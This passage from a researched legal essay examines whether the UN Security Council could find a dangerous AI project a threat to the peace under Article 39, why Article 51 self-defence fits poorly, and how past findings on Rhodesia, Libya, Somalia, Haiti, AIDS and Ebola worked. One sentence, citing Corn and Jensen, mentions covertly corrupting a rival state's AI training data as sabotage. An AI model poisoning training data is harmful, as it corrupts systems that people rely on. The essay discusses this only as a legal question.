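# Security Council findings of a threat to the peace for disease, climate change and artificial intelligence

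## Why Article 51 fits a feared AI catastrophe badly, and what the Security Council can do

The Security Council is the only United Nations body that can order states to act and authorise military force against a state that refuses. It can use those powers once it finds a "threat to the peace", the lowest of the three conditions in Article 39 of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty. For most of its history the Council reserved that finding for wars, weapons and collapsing states. Since 2000 its members have also debated HIV/AIDS, Ebola, COVID-19 and climate change, with mixed results, and since 2023 they have debated artificial intelligence (AI). The Charter's other route to force, the right of self-defence in Article 51, is badly suited to a dangerous AI project, so it matters whether the Council could find such a project a threat to the peace.

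### A strike on someone else's AI project

Suppose a government believes that a laboratory in another country is about to build an AI system that nobody will be able to control and that could kill people everywhere, including its own citizens. Diplomacy has failed, and the government is considering destroying the laboratory's data centre.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the view that powerful states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. A draft treaty against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) offers a legal basis for such action. Its article on *Protective Actions*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites Article 51 and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". The article would authorise cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips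 and military strikes on AI hardware, though states should normally try other steps first, including sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Bombing a foreign data centre clearly falls under this ban. The Charter leaves two accepted exceptions: self-defence under Article 51, and force that the Council authorises under Chapter VII. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, adds the consent of the state concerned.

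Consent can partly justify strikes under the draft treaty, since states that joined would have agreed to them in advance. But the draft also authorises strikes on states that never joined, and a treaty creates no obligations for an outsider without its agreement. To strike an outsider, a state would still have to rely on Article 51 or Council authorisation. It might have some legal room for covert methods. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to force, though it could still breach the separate rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs.

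### No attacker, no intent, no date

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". A state claiming this right must prove the attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States justified its 1987 strike on an Iranian oil platform partly by citing a missile attack on a ship, the *Sea Isle City*. The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had not proved that Iran attacked the ship, and that the alleged series of Iranian attacks was not an "armed attack" on the United States either. A government that had bombed an AI laboratory would have the same burden of proof and much less evidence. It could not point to a missile or any damage, and the people running the project would not have targeted it and would presumably be among the victims if the project went wrong.

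Lawyers disagree about how much the missing intent matters. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that most specialists think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it means to use force, and usually only if it means to use it against the state it hits. Buchan disagrees. When an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China condemned the act "whether deliberate or not". Buchan takes this and recent government statements on cyber operations as evidence that a breach depends on an act's effects rather than on fault. The embassy evidence is a little thin because, as Buchan concedes, China never named Article 2(4). On Buchan's view, a state can be in breach if its reconnaissance drone malfunctions, crashes and does extensive harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation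 and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) contains a similar reading of the Court's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. On that reading, the test for an armed attack is its "scale and effects", regardless of what the attacker intended.

If an AI system had already wrecked another country's power grid, arguing that the damage was unintended might not help the state behind the system. The victim would still have to show that the state caused the harm, that the harm was grave enough to count as an armed attack, and that the system's conduct was legally attributable to the state. Attribution is easy to show for an army's system but much harder for a private company's.

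An effects test applies to harm that has already happened, so it doesn't help against a model still in training, which has had no violent effects on anyone. Some lawyers, including Corn and Jensen, read Article 51 as also covering an imminent attack. Even so, Corn and Jensen concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, and they were considering a deliberate race for strategic advantage, which is much closer to an attack than an accident is. A feared accident might happen next month, in ten years or never, and the builders may know no better than anyone else. Using force against such an uncertain danger is preventive self-defence, a doctrine from the years after September 11, 2001. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* notes that this doctrine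 was legally contested from the start.

The draft treaty's answer is that the danger is so large and fast that a state that waits for the attack may have nobody left to defend. That is a serious moral argument, but as a reading of Article 51 it replaces the requirement of an armed attack with that of a large enough danger. A government could then make the same claim about a neighbour's virus laboratory or coal plants.

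*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that includes a version of the same draft, offers as a model the effort to stop an Iranian nuclear bomb, which included sanctions, cyber operations and military strikes. Part of that effort went through the Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran in resolution 1737 of 2006 and strengthened them in 2008, without anyone having to prove an armed attack. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, recounts the history of these sanctions.

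### Who sits on the Council and how it votes

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent; the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24 the UN's members give the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". Under Article 25 they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Under Article 103 their Charter duties prevail over those under any other treaty.

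Every Security Council decision needs nine votes. On non-procedural matters, Article 27(3) also requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any one of the five can veto a text by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. In practice, an abstention does not block a decision. For example, Resolution 146 on the Congo passed in 1960 although France abstained.

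Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council decisions under Chapter VI, the part of the Charter on peaceful settlement. No such rule applies to Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto enforcement measures against itself. Other states cannot remove the veto on their own, because any amendment to the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, as *Legal Nature of the Security Council* points out.

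### Chapter VI and Chapter VII

Chapter VI covers disputes whose continuance is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". The Council may investigate such a dispute, call on the parties to settle it, and recommend procedures or terms. Council members have since used the phrase for situations that they did not call a threat to the peace. In *The Security Council and COVID-19*, Villarreal (2021) takes the phrase's appearance in the 2020 resolution on the pandemic as a sign that the resolution leans towards Chapter VI.

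Chapter VII holds the powers of enforcement. Four articles do most of the work:

- **Article 39:** the Council determines that one of three conditions exists (aggression, a breach of the peace or, at the lowest level, a threat to it), and then recommends or decides on measures.
- **Article 40:** before doing so, it may call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to keep the situation from getting worse.
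- **Article 41:** it may impose measures short of armed force, including a full or partial halt to trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations.
- **Article 42:** if it considers those measures inadequate, it may take military action, which means authorising others to act, since the UN has no armed forces at its disposal, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains.

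Enforcement measures under Chapter VII are also exempt from Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". A government with an AI project on its territory would very likely call the project a domestic matter, but that objection would fail against enforcement measures that followed an Article 39 determination.

The Council once used Chapter VII sparingly. According to Security Council Report's *October 2013 Monthly Forecast* (2013), 10 of the 37 resolutions in 1990 were under Chapter VII, and 32 of the 53 in 2012 referred to it.

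Governments and lawyers have argued for decades about whether the Council can bind states without acting under Chapter VII. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said it can, reasoning that Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement measures binding, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it covered nothing else. France and the United Kingdom rejected this in the Council and insisted that only an Article 39 determination allows binding decisions, although the United Kingdom had told the same Court the opposite in 1949, in its case against Albania. Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, agrees with the Court and sorts the Council's powers into three tiers: a general power under Article 24, the power to investigate and recommend under Chapter VI, and enforcement under Chapter VII. Pobjie argues that even the general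 power allows binding decisions, so long as they are not coercive. The dispute does not affect sanctions or force, which both sides agree require Chapter VII.

### How to read a resolution

A resolution opens with a preamble, unnumbered paragraphs in which the Council recalls earlier texts and gives its reasons. An Article 39 determination often appears there. In the numbered paragraphs that follow, called operative paragraphs, the Council sets out what it wants done. The legal effect of each depends heavily on its opening verb.

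| Wording | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "determines" (that a threat to the peace exists) | Opens Chapter VII; orders nothing by itself | Resolution 54 (1948), Palestine |
| "decides" | Normally binding when it tells states what to do | Resolution 1701 (2006), arms embargo in Lebanon |
| "demands", "requires" | Suggests an order; the rest of the text has to confirm it | Resolution 1695 (2006), North Korean missiles |
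| "calls upon", "endorses" | Unclear; depends on context | Resolution 1803 (2008), a non-mandatory call to inspect Iranian cargo |
| "urges", "invites" | Encouragement only | Resolution 1782 (2007), Côte d'Ivoire |

The clearest binding resolutions have three features, which Security Council Report describes as a form of best practice: an Article 39 determination, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides" in the relevant paragraph. Many resolutions lack one of these. Resolution 1737 on Iran was clearly a Chapter VII measure but contained no express determination. Resolution 1701 had the determination and the verb but did not mention Chapter VII, because Lebanon had asked Council members to leave it out. Nor does invoking Chapter VII by itself show that a given paragraph is binding. In resolution 1782, the Council invoked it but only urged the Ivorian parties to cooperate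 with its sanctions experts.

A resolution may omit the phrase "Acting under Chapter VII" more for political reasons than legal ones. The phrase first appeared in a 1968 draft on Southern Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain, and many governments have since taken it as a hint that force may follow. China had strong reservations about using it against North Korea in 2006. The Council left it out of resolution 1695 but still demanded that North Korea suspend its missile programme, and the British and Japanese delegates both described the resolution as binding. When members accept Chapter VII but fear that invoking it would imply permission for war, they sometimes cite Article 41 specifically, which limits the resolution to measures short of force.

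When a resolution's meaning is unclear, the test from the Court's Namibia opinion is to consider its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes, and the surrounding circumstances. Only the Council can interpret its resolutions authoritatively, so the answer may come late. A year after resolution 1701, the Council referred to the "obligation of all member states" to enforce the Lebanon embargo, which did much to settle how it understood the resolution.

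A presidential statement is a weaker instrument. All fifteen members agree on the text, and the Council's president reads it out at a formal meeting. There is no vote and therefore no veto, but any member can block the statement by withholding agreement. In 2007 the Council issued 50 presidential statements and adopted 56 resolutions. It reserves sanctions, peacekeeping missions and authorisations of force for resolutions, and Security Council Report found no presidential statement that members had clearly meant to be binding. Members still bargain hard over the wording. In 2008 a French draft on Chad apparently asked states to support the government by "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for force, and other members insisted on milder language.

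States may not simply ignore such texts. The British judge Hersch Lauterpacht held that a state must at least consider a UN recommendation in good faith, and Security Council Report would extend that duty to presidential statements.

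## What counts as a threat to the peace

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council "shall determine the existence of any threat to the peace", or of a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these three terms, so the meaning of "threat to the peace" has to come from the records of the 1945 conference that wrote the Charter and from how the Council has applied the phrase since.

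The Security Council has found threats to the peace much more often than breaches of the peace. Wilson, in *Collective Security, 'Threats to the Peace', and the Ebola Outbreak*, counts only four situations that the Council has called a breach, all of them wars between states: Korea in 1950, the Falkland Islands in 1982, Iran and Iraq in 1987, and Kuwait in 1990.

### What the drafters left open

The delegates who met in San Francisco in 1945 worked from the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had drafted the year before. Several governments wanted to tighten the draft. Czechoslovakia, for example, suggested referring to the definitions of aggression in certain pre-war treaties, so that the Council would have to act automatically in some cases.

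Most of the committee on enforcement opposed listing the acts that would count as aggression. Its report, by the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour, is in the United Nations record of the conference and sets out the reasons. Warfare was changing too fast for anyone to list every form of aggression. An incomplete list would help an aggressor who chose a method not on it, and the Council might take unlisted acts less seriously. For listed acts, automatic enforcement might come too early. The committee therefore left the Council "the entire decision" on whether any of the three conditions now in Article 39 existed.

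The delegates argued about aggression, and left both that term and "threat to the peace" undefined. But the report gives some evidence of what they meant by a threat. A drafting subcommittee had proposed letting the Council choose whether to enforce against a threat, but requiring it to enforce against a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The committee found this too rigid and adopted a looser Chinese text by 35 votes to 1. It also recorded that the Council's freedom to hold back, or to try milder steps first, "refers above all to the presumption of a threat of war". It expected immediate enforcement if flagrant aggression endangered a member's existence. Most of these delegates therefore probably understood a threat to the peace as the prospect of war.

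Norway seems to have had a wider view of what could count as a threat to the peace. It proposed allowing the Council to take over the administration of a territory if the ruling state's continued control of it was a threat to the peace. Norway withdrew the proposal after others objected that naming one of the Council's powers might appear to exclude the rest.

Some governments also wanted stricter limits on the Council, including an explicit duty in this chapter to follow the organisation's purposes and principles. The committee thought this unnecessary because the duty already appeared elsewhere in the draft. That duty is now in Article 24(2). Fifty years later, it was the main limit on the Council that judges could find.

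According to an opinion article in The National (2026), "threat to the peace" was deliberately left undefined so that the Council could respond to unforeseen crises. The article describes this as a strength that has become a source of strain, because in practice the power to define a threat is inseparable from the interests of the five states with a veto.

### From oil tankers to a military coup

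The Council's early findings stayed fairly close to the 1945 idea of a threat to the peace. The 1948 finding on Palestine concerned a war, and in the early 1960s the Council treated the civil war in the Congo as a threat to the peace. Its finding on Southern Rhodesia departed further from that idea.

*Resolution 217* (1965), adopted soon after Rhodesia's white minority declared independence that November, determined that the situation's "continuance in time" threatened international peace and security. Five months later a tanker arrived at Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique with an oil pipeline to Rhodesia, and another was on its way. In *Resolution 221* (1966), the Council reasoned that the oil would help the illegal regime last longer and determined that "the resulting situation constitutes a threat to the peace". It asked Portugal not to let the oil through. It also called on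 Britain to stop tankers bound for Beira "by the use of force if necessary", and empowered Britain to seize one ship, the *Joanna V*, if she unloaded there. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including France and the Soviet Union.

An oil delivery is not an attack, and the Council didn't explain why the Rhodesian regime's survival endangered peace between states when the guerrilla war against it had barely begun. Pobjie, citing the lawyer Robert Cryer, sees the Rhodesian findings as the point when the idea of a threat to the peace began to cover respect for human rights.

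The next large step came in April 1991. Iraq had lost the Gulf War and was crushing uprisings at home, and Kurdish civilians were fleeing towards Turkey and Iran. In *Resolution 688* (1991), the Council condemned the repression, but was careful to identify the threat to peace in the region as the "massive flow of refugees towards and across international frontiers" and cross-border incursions. Members also recalled the Charter's rule on domestic jurisdiction and reaffirmed Iraq's sovereignty. Even so, Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against, and China and India abstained. The Council demanded that Iraq end the repression and insisted that it admit aid organisations, but did not invoke Chapter VII, impose sanctions or authorise force.

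On 31 January 1992 the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. The members' joint statement, the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), used broader language on security than any the Council had used before. The members agreed that the absence of war does not by itself ensure peace, and that non-military sources of instability "in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security.

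People who want the Council to act on climate or disease often start from this passage, but the next sentence weakens it considerably. In it, Council members assigned these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies", which suggests that they did not have the Council mainly in mind. They were much firmer on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, calling their spread a threat to international peace and security and committing themselves to preventing the spread of the technology behind them. The text was also a presidential statement rather than a resolution, and it triggered no enforcement measures.

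Two months later the Council acted against Libya. In December 1988 a bomb had destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans and wanted them handed over. In January 1992 the Council urged Libya to respond fully to these and related requests, but Libya did not do so. In *Resolution 748* (1992), the Council determined that Libya's failure to show "by concrete actions its renunciation of terrorism", and in particular to answer those requests, was a threat to international peace and security. Acting under Chapter VII, it ordered all states to ban flights to and from Libya, stop supplying it with arms and aircraft parts, and cut the number of Libyan diplomats on their territory. Ten members voted in favour, and China, India, Morocco, Zimbabwe and Cape Verde abstained.

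More than three years after the bombing, the Council based its finding on something Libya had failed to do. It did not state that another attack was coming. This was very different from the threat of war that the delegates in San Francisco had discussed, although there had already been a mass killing and the Council believed a government was connected to it.

The Somali state had collapsed, leaving no effective government to accuse. Armed factions were fighting over what was left, and looting and roadblocks kept food from starving people. In *Resolution 794* of December 1992, the Council determined that "the magnitude of the human tragedy caused by the conflict", made worse by the obstacles to aid, was a threat to international peace and security. It authorised force to make relief deliveries safe, and American troops led the operation. In the Iraqi case the Council had pointed to refugees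 and incursions across borders, but in Somalia it treated suffering inside one country as the threat itself. Members stressed the "unique character" of the situation, presumably so that nobody would treat it as a general rule.

Haiti's army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, but there was no civil war. The ousted government still held Haiti's seat at the UN, and its representative asked the Council to make an existing regional trade embargo binding on all states. In *Resolution 841* of June 1993, the Council determined that "in these unique and exceptional circumstances" the continuation of the situation threatened international peace and security in the region, and it imposed an oil and arms embargo under Chapter VII. Its stated concerns included the prospect of more Haitians fleeing to neighbouring countries. Members also relied heavily on the Haitian request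 and on earlier action by the Organization of American States and the General Assembly.

Each of these findings was about a particular country. From 2001 the Council also applied the wording to general dangers, above all international terrorism (resolution 1373) and the spread of weapons of mass destruction (resolution 1540).

Only the Beira tankers finding, among those from Rhodesia to Haiti, uses the exact Article 39 phrase "threat to the peace". The others refer to "international peace and security". Pobjie argues that these are separate legal categories and that a threat to the peace is the more serious one, requiring harm that is both more likely and greater. The Council itself has not observed this distinction. Libya, Somalia and Haiti were clearly Chapter VII cases despite the looser wording, because the Council went on to use its Chapter VII powers. Resolution 688 is harder to classify.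 Because of the same ambiguity, Wilson counts the Council's 2014 resolution on Ebola as a finding of a threat to the peace and Pobjie does not.

### Does the label have any content?

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who wrote an early commentary on the Charter, held in a 1950 passage quoted by Pobjie that deciding what counts as a threat to the peace is "completely within the discretion of the Security Council". Kelsen did not find the word "peace" especially vague, and wrote that in ordinary usage international peace meant the absence of force between states. On this view, the Council can go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, even when that meaning is fairly narrow. Nigel White later argued similarly that there is often no factual difference between a threat to the peace and the weaker endangerment wording, and that the terms are "labels" that reflect the political climate in the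 Council.

The Beira finding is good evidence for Kelsen's view, because it is hard to think of a definition, written in advance, that would cover a tanker in a Mozambican port. Libya fits too, since the Council treated a government's failure to meet its requests as the threat itself. But if the Council could apply the label to anything, it would be odd for members to word their findings so carefully. They put refugees and borders into the Iraqi text and "unique" into the Somali and Haitian ones. These phrases may well have been included only to win votes from governments that dislike intervention, but that means governments bargain as if the words had some content and as if a finding could be used against them later. Kelsen's view is mainly about who decides, so it gives a government almost no help in predicting whether the next case will succeed.

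Other lawyers think there has to be some connection with armed conflict. Michael Matheson, a former US State Department lawyer whom Pobjie cites, observed in 2006 that the Council had treated internal crises as threats where there was "a plausible concern" that they might lead to international conflict or destabilise neighbouring countries. Anne Peters, writing in 2014 about the Council's interest in wildlife poaching, took a looser view. Peters accepted that the idea of peace had expanded, but thought it still seemed to have some cross-border element.

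Iraq fits this view almost perfectly. So does Libya, since the underlying act was an international bombing and the preamble of the Libya resolution refers to the ban on force in Article 2(4). Somalia certainly had an armed conflict, although the Council did not base its finding on danger to the neighbours. Rhodesia and Haiti are the difficult cases. Haiti does not qualify if the requirement is a war already under way, and Rhodesia in 1966 barely does. Both qualify if a plausible chance of instability across a border is enough, but so would many other events, including a bad harvest or a banking crisis. The looser requirement describes past practice well but rules out very little.

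The widest view is that peace includes human security, meaning the safety of people as well as of states. The UN Development Programme popularised the term in its 1994 *Human Development Report*, which applied it to chronic dangers such as hunger, disease and repression, and to sudden disruptions of daily life, under seven headings that included health and the environment. Wilson sees "a clear trend" towards this approach in the Council's work, and points out that Article 39 does not require an armed attack, a military threat or even a dispute. Pobjie quotes a similar view from Cryer, who wrote in 1996 that peace had come to include "common interests of humanity", and that violating them could be a threat wherever it happened. Pobjie is less certain about Article 39, since the practice might show that the Council now protects people for their own sake, or only that it has noticed more ways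 for traditional conflicts to start.

Somalia is the strongest support for the human security view, and Haiti is a reasonable second, since the harm there was largely the loss of an elected government and the fear that followed. The 1992 summit statement also supports this view. But in the Iraqi case, the Council condemned severe repression and still identified the threat as its effects across the border. Even in Somalia, it described the tragedy as "caused by the conflict". Hunger, disease and repression have killed enormous numbers of people since 1945, yet the Council has mostly not called them threats to the peace unless they came with fighting, displacement or the collapse of a state.

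None of these views is complete, but they are more compatible than they look. Kelsen was broadly right that the Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace. It usually gives reasons of the kind Matheson describes, and since the 1990s its motive has often been concern for human beings. A proposal based only on that concern, with no plausible route to violence or instability, would have little to support it except the summit statement.

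### Legal limits and the courts

The most important judgment on the limits of Article 39 came from a criminal trial. In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to set up a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY. The first defendant to stand trial there, the Bosnian Serb Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. The trial judges thought they had no authority to examine the question. The appeals judges disagreed, and in October 1995 they ruled that their own tribunal was lawful.

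In its 1995 Tadić decision, the Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal said that an act of aggression is more suited to legal determination, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept". Even so, finding a threat is "not a totally unfettered discretion". The UN Charter created the Council, so the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. The committee in San Francisco had thought it unnecessary to repeat this duty.

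In *Tadić*, the ICTY judges expressly declined to go further into the limits on what counts as a threat to the peace, although people quote the decision as if it had settled them. The judges had no need to go further, since a war was going on in the former Yugoslavia and Tadić had by then stopped contesting the finding of a threat. They confirmed that civil wars count, citing the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as settled practice that UN members generally accept, but they did not have to consider a situation without fighting.

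The purposes of the UN also do little to limit what the Council can call a threat to the peace. Under Article 1 of the Charter, they include preventing and removing threats to the peace, promoting human rights, and cooperating on economic, social and humanitarian problems. It would be hard to show that a finding on a pandemic or a dangerous technology contradicted any of these purposes. Critics would be more persuasive in arguing that the Charter gives such problems to other UN bodies, or that they belong under the Council's general responsibility in Article 24(1) and not under Article 39.

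Lawyers have proposed further limits, which Pobjie collects. The Council must act in good faith, though bad faith is difficult to prove. It must also respect *jus cogens*, the small set of rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart. In the Bosnian genocide case in 1993, Judge Elihu Lauterpacht argued that the Council's power must have a limit, because otherwise a resolution could require states to take part in genocide. Inger Österdahl, who wrote a book on Article 39, considered *jus cogens* to be really the only legal limit. These rules might make a particular sanction unlawful, but they do not help define a threat.

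It is also unclear who would enforce limits on the Council's discretion. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice stated that it has no powers of "judicial review or appeal" over the decisions of UN organs. The ICTY judges pointed out that the Court still considered objections to the relevant resolutions, because it could not otherwise answer the question before it. They claimed the same incidental power for themselves. But they accepted that the wider the Council's discretion is, the less scope judges have to review its decisions, and they gave a "manifest contradiction" with the Charter's purposes and principles as an example of when judges could intervene.

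Libya came closest to testing a Council finding of a threat to the peace in court. In March 1992 it sued Britain and the United States at the International Court over Lockerbie. It argued that the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aircraft entitled it to try the two suspects itself, and it asked the Court to protect that right while the case continued. The Council adopted resolution 748 three days after the hearings on this request ended on 28 March. In April the Court refused the request by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that Libya's duty under Article 25 appeared to cover resolution 748 and, under Article 103, prevailed over the Montreal Convention. It added that it was not deciding definitively on the resolution's legal effect. In 1998 the Court ruled, over British and American objections, that the case could go ahead, but the parties settled and dropped it in 2003.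 The Court therefore never decided whether a failure to hand over two suspects, years after a bombing, could be a threat to the peace.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had more success in the European Union's courts. In 2001 a Council committee put him on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda, and the EU passed a regulation freezing his assets to comply. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it applied to him, because the EU had given him no real chance to learn of the evidence or answer it. He won again in 2013, after the UN had already removed his name from the list. The judges insisted that they were reviewing an EU law and not the Council's resolution, and the case was about fair procedure rather than whether terrorism threatened the peace. *Kadi* shows that a court can obstruct sanctions against a particular person or company when a government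 carries them out, but it offers little support for a challenge to an Article 39 determination.

Erika de Wet, whose book on the Council's Chapter VII powers Pobjie cites, concludes that the International Court has only a limited role in reviewing the Council. She proposes that states be able, as a last resort, to reject an illegal resolution on their own authority. This would put some pressure on the Council, but it would also give any government under sanctions an excuse to ignore them. Wilson thinks that a finding would exceed the Council's legal powers only in extreme cases. In practice, the stronger check is that supporters of a finding must first get nine votes and avoid a veto.

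### Features that past findings shared

The cases from Rhodesia to Haiti share several features. None is a legal requirement, and most are only weakly present in at least one case. But a new danger with all of these features looks like something the Council has dealt with before, whereas members would have to extend the meaning of "threat to the peace" much further to cover a danger with none.

- Effects across borders. Refugees left Iraq, the Council expected more to leave Haiti, and the Lockerbie bomb destroyed an international flight. Somalia is the weakest case, because the Council relied on suffering inside the country.
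- Harm that already exists. People had died at Lockerbie and were starving in Somalia, the Iraqi army was driving out civilians, and illegal governments held power in Rhodesia and Haiti. The Council often worried about what would come next, but it started from something that had happened.
- A link to violence. This is obvious for Iraq, Libya and Somalia. In Haiti it was a military coup and the fear of persecution, and in Rhodesia mostly the prospect of a wider conflict.
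- An actor who can be told to do something. The Council could tell Portugal to keep a pipeline shut, Iraq to stop its repression, Libya to renounce terrorism, and Haiti's military rulers to give way. Even in Somalia there were armed factions who could stop blocking food.

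## HIV/AIDS and Ebola: the first health resolutions

AIDS and Ebola had both crossed borders and killed many people before Security Council members took them up. Diplomats could argue that either epidemic might lead to violence, though they had much better evidence for Ebola than for AIDS. But neither disease involved an actor that the Council could order to stop. In 2000 the Council stopped well short of calling AIDS a threat to the peace. In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, but it then made only requests.

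### The AIDS debate of January 2000

The United States held the Council's monthly presidency in January 2000. Its ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, devoted the first meeting of the year to AIDS in Africa and gave the chair to Vice President Al Gore. Gore (2000) pointed out in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Vice President Al Gore* that the Council had met more than 4,000 times without discussing a health issue as a security threat. According to a United Nations (2000) press release, he wanted "a new agenda for world security" that would also cover the environment, drugs, corruption and terrorism.

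Holbrooke based his case on the scale of the pandemic. Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony* reports that 33.6 million people had HIV, 23.3 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and that Holbrooke considered the pandemic as great a threat to international security as any military conflict. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS On Peace and Security* (2000), UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan argued that AIDS was overwhelming health services, orphaning millions of children and killing health workers and teachers, which was causing social and economic crises that threatened political stability.

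The meeting lasted more than seven hours and had over 40 speakers. China and Russia refused to take part, insisting that the Council was not the proper forum. Since either could veto a resolution, the Americans needed a text both could accept.

### Resolution 1308

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1308* (2000) unanimously on 17 July. China and Russia may have been able to support it because its wording is weak. The preamble stresses that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". A risk is less than a threat, "may" makes it less certain, and the statement applies only if the pandemic is left unchecked. It also omits the word "international" before "stability and security". Even the wording in Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which refers to situations "likely" to endanger international peace and security, is stronger.

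The Council made no Article 39 determination about AIDS. Burci and Quirin, both then lawyers at the World Health Organization (WHO), wrote in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (2014) that the Council "eventually shied away from classifying HIV/AIDS as a threat".

Nearly all six operative paragraphs are about peacekeepers. The Council expressed concern about the damage AIDS might do to their health. It encouraged interested governments to consider long-term plans for educating, counselling and treating the troops they send on missions, and for offering them voluntary and confidential testing. It used the strongest verb in these paragraphs, "requests", only with the Secretary-General, whom it asked to give peacekeepers more training in prevention. It also encouraged cooperation between governments and with UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on the disease. In the last paragraph it expressed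 "keen interest" in further discussion among UN bodies, governments and industry about access to treatment.

This narrow focus helped because the Council creates peacekeeping missions and sets their mandates, which made it hard to argue that peacekeepers' health was outside its remit. Some delegates still had doubts, according to a summary of the July meeting by the United Nations (2000). Namibia's delegate thought that AIDS did not fall directly under the Council's purview, and Indonesia's delegate questioned whether AIDS and peacekeeping "were genuinely interrelated". Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, argued that AIDS could worsen political and ethnic tensions and so contribute to armed conflict, but accepted that the Council did not have the primary responsibility for tackling the disease.

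Malawi's delegate argued that violence could not be the only thing spreading the disease, because Botswana, South Africa and Zimbabwe were among the worst affected countries and had been largely stable for the past decade. The same fact counts against the link that Annan and Greenstock had proposed, since very high infection rates had not brought war to those three countries. Annan and Greenstock were making a forecast, and in July 2000 there was little evidence to confirm it.

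The Council returned to AIDS in June 2011 with resolution 1983. According to The Global Observatory, the Council recognised HIV as a challenge to the "progress and stability of societies" and called for prevention and treatment within peacekeeping mandates. In 2000 the Council had mainly wanted to protect peacekeepers from the disease, but by 2011 it also saw peacekeeping missions as a way to fight it. The Council again did not call AIDS a threat to international peace and security.

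Nana Poku, whom The Global Observatory cites, credits resolution 1308 with leading to the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, and PEPFAR, the American emergency programme for AIDS relief. Poku also thinks the resolution "helped to avert a crisis of unimaginable proportions" by recasting a disease of poor countries as a security risk that rich ones would take seriously.

The Security Council's attention to AIDS may have helped bring about the Global Fund and PEPFAR, but this is hard to show. The Council asked for no money in resolution 1308, and other efforts against AIDS were already under way. More than 10,000 people had just met in Durban for the international AIDS conference, the General Assembly had put AIDS on its agenda, several drug companies had agreed to start cutting prices for affected countries, and France had put forward practical proposals that included an international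 solidarity fund. UNAIDS was even discussing the training of peacekeepers with the UN's peacekeeping department before the vote. The Council's January debate probably helped to win the attention of foreign ministries and heads of government. It seems much less likely that the Global Fund and PEPFAR depended on the resolution, which dealt with testing and counselling for troops.

### Ebola in West Africa

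The West African outbreak of Ebola, a virus that kills a large share of the people it infects, began in Guinea in late 2013. Wilson recounts that Guinea's health ministry reported it to WHO on 23 March 2014, and that by 1 April WHO was also reporting on cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 8 August WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern". This is a formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, the agreed rules on the international spread of disease, which took their current form in 2005. It allows WHO's Director-General to issue non-binding temporary recommendations to governments.

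The Council voted on 18 September, 41 days after WHO's declaration and nearly six months after Guinea's report. Reported cases were rising fast at the time and continued to rise for months:

| Date | Reported cases | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2014 | over 5,500 | over 2,500 |
| 22 October 2014 | 9,911 | 4,868 |
| 3 December 2014 (three worst-hit countries) | over 17,000 | over 6,000 |
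| Mid-January 2015 | 21,724 | 8,641 |

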